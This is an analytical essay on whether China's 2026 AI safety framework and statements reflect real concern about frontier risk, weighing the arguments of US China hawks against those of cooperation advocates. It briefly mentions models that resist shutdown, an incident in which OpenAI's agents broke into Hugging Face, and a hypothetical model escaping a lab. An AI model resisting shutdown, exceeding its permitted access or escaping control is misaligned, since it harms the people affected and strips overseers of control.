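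Concordia AI titled its 23 September 2026 briefing on Framework 3.0 "What China's new AI safety framework tells us before Xi meets Trump", treating the text as a clue to China's position in the coming talks. Sheehan and Singer had not seen the previous version as preparation for any agreement. Both readings can be right, because a text officials write for domestic use may be a better guide to their views than one they write for foreign negotiators.

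The summit also showed what China was willing to agree to. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, a newsletter from the US think tank SCSP, reports that the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about incidents, but that neither agreed to slow down. Earlier that month China's foreign ministry had dismissed calls by American AI leaders for a slowdown as "fearmongering", and Chinese state media had called the idea a "Cold War playbook".

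The ministry's reaction is hard to reconcile with a belief that loss of control is both likely and near, and it fits CAICT's ranking from the year before quite well. But it doesn't prove that Chinese officials think the danger is imaginary, because a country that is behind has good reason to be suspicious when those ahead propose that everyone slow down.

In November 2026, *Qiushi*, the party's theory journal, warned of a possible threat to human survival. jacquesthibs reports that Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Two years earlier, Sheehan had described a government that was increasingly concerned about safety but still caught up in competition. The new assessment goes further on the warning's prominence, but it is about language, not policy.

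jacquesthibs also has the impression that Chinese AI companies now believe in AGI but not in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If so, they may take misuse seriously and still see little danger of losing control. Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". In September, TC260 had asked for vigilance about the same trend.

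## Why do hawks and cooperation advocates give the same texts different weight?

China hawks and cooperation advocates have mostly read the same documents and agree on many of the facts. They disagree about how much a document can show, what Beijing wants from talks on AI, and whether a Chinese government worried about AI risk would accept limits on its own developers.

### What each camp believes

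McGuire, who led US policy on AI and China at President Biden's National Security Council, argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that China has little "willingness to make and abide by robust international commitments" on AI safety. In McGuire's view, Beijing mainly fears falling further behind the United States and sees safety talks as a way to get the technology it needs to catch up. McGuire recommends a narrow dialogue together with "maximum pressure", meaning export controls tight enough to widen the American lead.

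Melanie Hart, a former State Department official now at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, also doubts Beijing's motives. She said in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* that Beijing had used the talks under Biden primarily "to gather information about the United States", but she still thinks the subject is dangerous enough to justify talking.

Among cooperation advocates, MIRI uses the Framework most directly. In a memo, it argues that China has "consistently signaled a willingness to engage on global AI governance" and supports this with thirteen entries. One covers Framework 3.0, including its passages on self-improving AI and models that resist shutdown.

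Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, relies more on what Chinese institutions have done, pointing to Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had said the lab's results were similar to Anthropic's. Singer concluded that recognition of these risks was "no longer one-sided". Others have argued for cooperation mainly because of the danger of escalation. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, urged Trump to strike an "AI deal" with China on those grounds.

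The views of hawks and cooperation advocates overlap. Singer and McGuire both reject "chips for safety", a bargain in which Washington would relax export controls in return for Chinese safety promises. McGuire accepts that both countries have an interest in keeping AI-designed biological weapons away from terrorists. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, supports talks but thinks binding agreements with strong enforcement are probably impossible for now.

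### Does Beijing keep voluntary promises?

McGuire argues largely from China's approach to arms control. China has long refused substantive arms control with the United States, and McGuire thinks it has a poor record of keeping the commitments it did make. Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. McGuire expects Beijing to see any limit on its AI the same way, and adds that nobody could verify an agreement on such limits.

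The companies' record gives this argument some support. Z.ai still had not published a safety policy long after its deadline, though some Western signatories have also missed or weakened their promises. But broken promises are better evidence of unreliability than of a lack of concern. A government could fear losing control of AI and still cheat on an agreement because it expected the other side to cheat.

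McGuire's point about verification is strong for secret training runs but too sweeping for published models. If China promised that its companies would not release open models above a certain level of hacking ability, anyone could download and test new models to see whether it had kept its word, though by then it would be too late to recall a dangerous one.

Sheehan proposes "AI safety in parallel", an approach that avoids depending on promises. Each country reduces risks because its own security requires it, whatever the other does. Talks help by spreading good testing methods and letting each side see what the other is doing. Sheehan suggests that a technique that made models 25% safer and only 2% more capable would probably be worth sharing even with an adversary.

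This makes Beijing's record much less important, but only for precautions that a country would want to take alone. If safety required both countries to slow down, each would need some assurance that the other was doing so, and McGuire's objection would apply again.

### Whom does TC260 speak for?

MIRI describes its memo as a collection of statements from the Chinese government and prominent figures. The memo lists TC260, a standards committee, alongside Xi, the premier and several scientists, though their authority differs greatly. The scientist Zeng Yi appears in four of the thirteen entries. His warnings about extinction are probably sincere, but neither he nor TC260 can commit the Chinese state to anything.

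Cooperation advocates can reply that the committee's ideas have since reached more senior leaders. The Straits Times traced the concern about loss of control from Framework 1.0 to Xi's speech in July 2026. But two months later, the state security minister left loss of control out of his list of AI dangers.

Sheehan asked people involved in the process what the safety passages in Framework 2.0 meant. Their answer, as Sheehan told ChinaTalk, was that the subject was on the agenda, but "we don't know what we think about it". This account is secondhand and dates from September 2025, but it is unusually direct evidence. It undermines the idea that the Framework announced a decision to act. It also fits poorly with the idea that the warnings were only for show, because officials writing propaganda would presumably have known what position they were taking.

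### What do the words cost?

Hawks discount the texts because they think issuing them requires almost no sacrifice. Some of the best support for this view comes from Gewirtz, one of the Americans who worked hardest to get AI onto the leaders' agenda. He told ChinaTalk that Beijing at first gave the Biden administration "the cold shoulder", then gradually realised that including AI safety had no major downside. If so, China's agreement to talk was weak evidence of concern.

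Advocates can point out that China has produced many such texts and has also done some work that takes more effort than writing them. In a column that Jewish World Review carried, Thorbecke cited a rise of roughly 60% in China's monthly output of papers on frontier safety between June 2025 and April 2026. Thorbecke thought that China already took the risks seriously and that the difficulty was persuading its officials that "AI safety is not another name for holding China back".

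### How the same text can produce different conclusions

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief based on evidence, shows why hawks and cooperation advocates can read the same document and still disagree widely. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

A reader who is 30% confident that China's leaders are seriously concerned about frontier risk starts with odds of 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43, which is the probability that they are concerned divided by the probability that they aren't. The reader then multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the concern is real than if it isn't.

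- For a text that is 1.5 times as likely if the concern is real, the new odds are 0.43 × 1.5 = 0.64. Converted back into a probability, that is 0.64 / 1.64, or about 39%.
- For an act that is 8 times as likely, the new odds are 0.43 × 8, or about 3.43. That is 3.43 / 4.43, or about 77%.

| Starting belief in serious concern | After the text (1.5 times as likely) | After the act (8 times as likely) |
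|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 47% |
| 30% | 39% | 77% |
| 60% | 69% | 92% |

The camps may also disagree about the likelihood ratio. A hawk who starts at 10% might think that almost any government would publish such a text, and use a ratio of 1.1. An advocate who starts at 60% might think that an indifferent regulator would have left out self-replication, and use a ratio of 3. After reading the text, the hawk is at 11% and the advocate at 82%, so the gap between them grows from 50 percentage points to 71. If they then see an act that both consider 8 times as likely if the concern is real, the hawk rises to 49% and the advocate to 97%, and the gap narrows to 48 points.

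A long list of texts can be persuasive too. Five independent texts with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each would raise a belief from 30% to about 76%, almost as much as the single act. This is the best defence of a memo like MIRI's, but it requires the texts to be independent, and two of the memo's texts, Framework 3.0 and Xi's July speech, are not independent.

What a government hasn't done is also evidence of how worried it is. Suppose a worried government had a 40% chance of setting a stopping rule for its strongest models by now, and an unworried one had a 5% chance. The absence of such a rule would then lower the probability that the government is worried from 30% to about 21%. A cooperation advocate who counts every new warning as evidence should also count the absence of a rule.

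### Other motives, and the attack on Anthropic's slowdown plan

Hawks suspect that Beijing talks about safety to get American technology, slow American developers or gain influence abroad. The last motive is hard to deny, since Xi used his July speech to encourage more countries to accept China's lead. But a government can want to write the international rules and also believe they are necessary.

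The evidence on technology is more mixed. McGuire reports that Washington sent technical experts to the only official AI dialogue of the Biden years, held in Geneva in May 2024, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. Singer gives a similar account. Yet by May 2026, Washington had approved sales of Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip to about ten Chinese companies, but Nvidia had not delivered any, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). Gewirtz said that Chinese regulators were blocking the purchases.

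This weakens the idea that China would treat safety talks simply as a way to buy more American hardware. It doesn't refute McGuire, because Beijing may still want the best chips and the machines that make them. It also shows that Beijing will hold back its own AI companies when it cares enough about a danger, in this case dependence on American suppliers. Beijing has not made a comparable sacrifice to prevent loss of control.

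On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay proposing a framework for slowing frontier AI development, which Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed. If Beijing mainly wanted American developers to slow down, it could have welcomed the plan or kept quiet while its rivals restrained themselves. Instead, the state-backed newspaper Global Times called the plan a "Cold War playbook", as The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026) reported.

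A hawk could take Beijing's attack on Amodei's slowdown plan as proof that China's concern about AI is insincere, but Amodei had also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a Global Times article republished by People's Daily, quotes his claim that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger". ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry was also responding to a call to curb China's AI capabilities.

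A worried Chinese government would have rejected this package almost as readily as an indifferent one. If a worried government had an 80% chance of attacking it and an indifferent one had a 90% chance, the attack would lower a 30% belief that the government is worried only to about 28%. The attack also came in a tabloid editorial, and anyone who discounts the Framework because TC260 doesn't speak for China's leaders should be careful about treating that editorial as the leaders' considered view.

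One passage in the editorial supports the hawks. The Global Times, a state newspaper, argued that shutting China out of AI innovation would raise the "risks of loss of control in global AI development". It was citing the danger to argue for giving China access, and it could have done that without believing the danger was real.

A slowdown plan that treated both countries equally and left out chips would be a better test. Around the start of September, China's state broadcaster CCTV published a post that seemed to ask for something like this. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a liberal US think tank, says the post set two conditions for talks: the two sides should separate genuine security threats from "merely technological competition", and Washington should prove that any rules would also bind American companies.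 The post also raised possible joint testing and regulation of capabilities that could cause serious harm. CCTV gave up nothing by publishing this, but Washington could find out whether Beijing meant it by proposing such tests.

### Would a worried China accept limits?

Agreement about how concerned China is would not settle the argument about policy. Suppose both camps put the probability of serious concern at 77%, and both think that an unworried China would never accept limits on its best models. If the hawk thinks a worried China would have a 10% chance of accepting limits and the advocate thinks 40%, their overall estimates that China would accept them are about 8% and 31%. These numbers are also invented, but the disagreement about what a worried China would accept is probably the more important one, and more warnings from TC260 would not resolve it.

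The Center for American Progress bases its case for cooperation on "mutual self-interest", not trust. It argues that Chinese leaders have reason to worry because a rogue AI could threaten the Communist Party's rule. But it adds that these leaders probably see the greatest danger in an American lab rushing out a new model, because they believe their own labs are under control. In that case, their fear would make them want limits on American companies without making them more willing to limit Chinese ones.

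McGuire thinks the United States can change this calculation by widening its lead in AI. McGuire estimated that China was eight months behind at the time and that much tighter export controls could stretch the gap to 18 or 24 months. Beijing would then have reason to fear American AI, so it would accept limits on its own models in return for even modest limits on American ones. It would also be more likely to comply, because it would expect the United States to detect cheating and retaliate.

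Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argues in AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* that when each country looks for safety in a technological lead, both may end up less secure unless they agree on common guardrails. If China felt it was falling behind, it might cut back on testing to catch up. More pressure would also strengthen the suspicion that Americans use safety as an excuse for containment. McGuire answers that the alternatives are worse, because Washington would have to either help China catch up and hope for the best, or wait for a disaster to change Beijing's mind.

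Both sides also appeal to the Cold War. In a 2023 article on the CNAS website, Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told an interviewer that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty despite terrible relations. McGuire notes that their nuclear negotiations achieved nothing of substance until the Cuban Missile Crisis frightened both governments, and that Chinese leaders have had no similar experience.

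The treaty mainly stopped other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, while the superpowers kept theirs. An agreement to keep dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists would have the same attraction, since neither government would have to give up much itself. The treaty is a weaker precedent for an agreement to slow the development of the most capable models, because both governments would have to give up more.

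Even the easier agreement may appeal less to Beijing than Americans assume. Sheehan suggested to ChinaTalk that Chinese officials worry less than American ones about attacks by foreign terrorists, and so have been more sceptical about the risk of AI-designed weapons. Gewirtz disagreed. He argued that the party under Xi constantly plans for catastrophes, and that its relative calm came from assumptions about AI that might be changing.

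### What the 2026 talks have tested

Trump and Xi agreed to start an official AI dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Bessent, the US treasury secretary, expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to begin. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the September exchanges as part of consultations on economic and trade issues.

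Before the May summit, Hart proposed a simple test of China's intentions: "We want to see the technical experts showing up at the table." Trade consultations are a poor setting for this test, because negotiators can easily link safety to chips and tariffs. Bessent was due to lead the American delegation, so a critic in Beijing could have doubted Washington's intentions on the same grounds.

Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In November, Bessent added that the dialogue would cover methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But two days before the leaders met again, in Shenzhen, neither government had explained who would staff the channel or what would happen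 after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The channel came roughly two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. McGuire mentions that Washington and Moscow took nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis to agree on their hotline, so the speed is mildly encouraging for people who think incidents can change governments' behaviour. However, the Americans and Soviets also signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests in the same year as the hotline agreement, and the 2026 talks have produced no limits on anyone's models.

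The Shenzhen meeting produced one result McGuire had not expected. In 2024, Xi and Biden had agreed that humans would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. McGuire thought nuclear weapons were likely "a class of one", because neither country would give up AI's advantages in any other military field. In November 2026, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

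This weakens McGuire's claim only slightly. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), China's account of the meeting includes Xi's call for the two countries to keep AI under human control but describes no specific safety mechanism. "Involved" is also vague. An officer who approved a long list of targets chosen by AI would count as involved, so neither army would have given up much.

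The timing of Xi's meeting with Trump is some evidence against the view that Beijing talks about safety only to get chips. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those it rents in overseas data centres. Xi still attended and urged cooperation on AI risks. But China was hosting the regional summit and had tariffs to negotiate, so it had other good reasons not to cancel.

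So far, the results fit both camps' expectations. McGuire predicted that Beijing would avoid meaningful constraints, and it has. Michael Jinghan Zeng of City University of Hong Kong told AFP in May (carried by Hürriyet Daily News) that the leaders might "commit to some rhetorical signal" as a basis for later cooperation, which is close to what they did. Sheehan also had very low expectations of a grand bargain.

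The talks have not really tested whether China would accept limits, because Washington doesn't seem to have offered any that would bind both countries. Before the September round, Washington floated asking American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves", according to a Reuters report that the Center for American Progress quotes. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said that month he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. In Shenzhen he opposed global rules that might constrain AI.

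### Would they read an American pledge the same way?

OpenAI and Z.ai both signed the Seoul commitments, which include a promise to hold back a model in extreme cases. A hawk who trusts OpenAI's signature but dismisses Z.ai's needs to explain the difference. One possible reason is that American companies face more outside pressure. State attorneys general have opened investigations into OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. But the Chinese state can refuse to let a public chatbot launch. If Beijing chose to enforce Z.ai's pledge, the company might find it harder to escape than OpenAI would find its own.

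The hawks' argument about China's refusal to slow down has a similar problem. Bessent said in September that the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Within days, Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". If Beijing's rejection of Amodei's plan proves that it isn't worried about AI, Trump's rejection should prove the same about Washington. But both governments could be refusing to slow down because they fear losing the race.

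Cooperation advocates should judge Xi's statements on AI by China's policies, as they would judge American statements by American policies. Bessent has spoken of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", which is very close to Xi's demand that AI always remain under human control. Few advocates would conclude from Bessent's sentence that the Trump administration is ready to restrain American laboratories. They might give Xi's words somewhat more weight because Chinese ministries treat them as instructions, but outsiders can check that by watching what the ministries do next.

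Chinese commentators discount American statements much as hawks discount Chinese ones. The Global Times attributed Amodei's proposals to commercial interests. Fudan's analysis calls chips the most "readily verifiable test" of both sides' sincerity, so it also treats acts that require sacrifice as better evidence than words. But each side has chosen a test that the other is likely to fail for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

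Sheehan says he would change his mind about the talks if Chinese officials only wanted to trade safety promises for looser chip controls. In that case, he thinks the Americans should walk away. He also expects detailed conversations to show whether the other side has put serious thought and effort into a risk, though they can't guarantee that it will act. Hart's test could count in China's favour if Beijing started sending people who build and test models.

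It is harder to say what would persuade McGuire while the American lead over China remains small. McGuire thinks that China is unlikely to sign a meaningful agreement, that nobody could verify one, and that China would probably break it. Someone who holds all three views could dismiss even a signed treaty. But if tighter controls stretched the American lead to two years and Beijing still refused to negotiate over limits, or raced harder, the case for maximum pressure as a route to safety would be much weaker.

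The incident channel could soon provide evidence that both camps ought to accept. Suppose a Chinese model escaped from a laboratory and Beijing told Washington before anyone else noticed. An indifferent government would be unlikely to do this, because it would embarrass the developer, reveal something about China's capabilities and give American hawks an argument for new restrictions. If foreign researchers discovered the escape first, and Beijing had known and kept quiet, cooperation advocates would have to lower their estimate of Beijing's concern.
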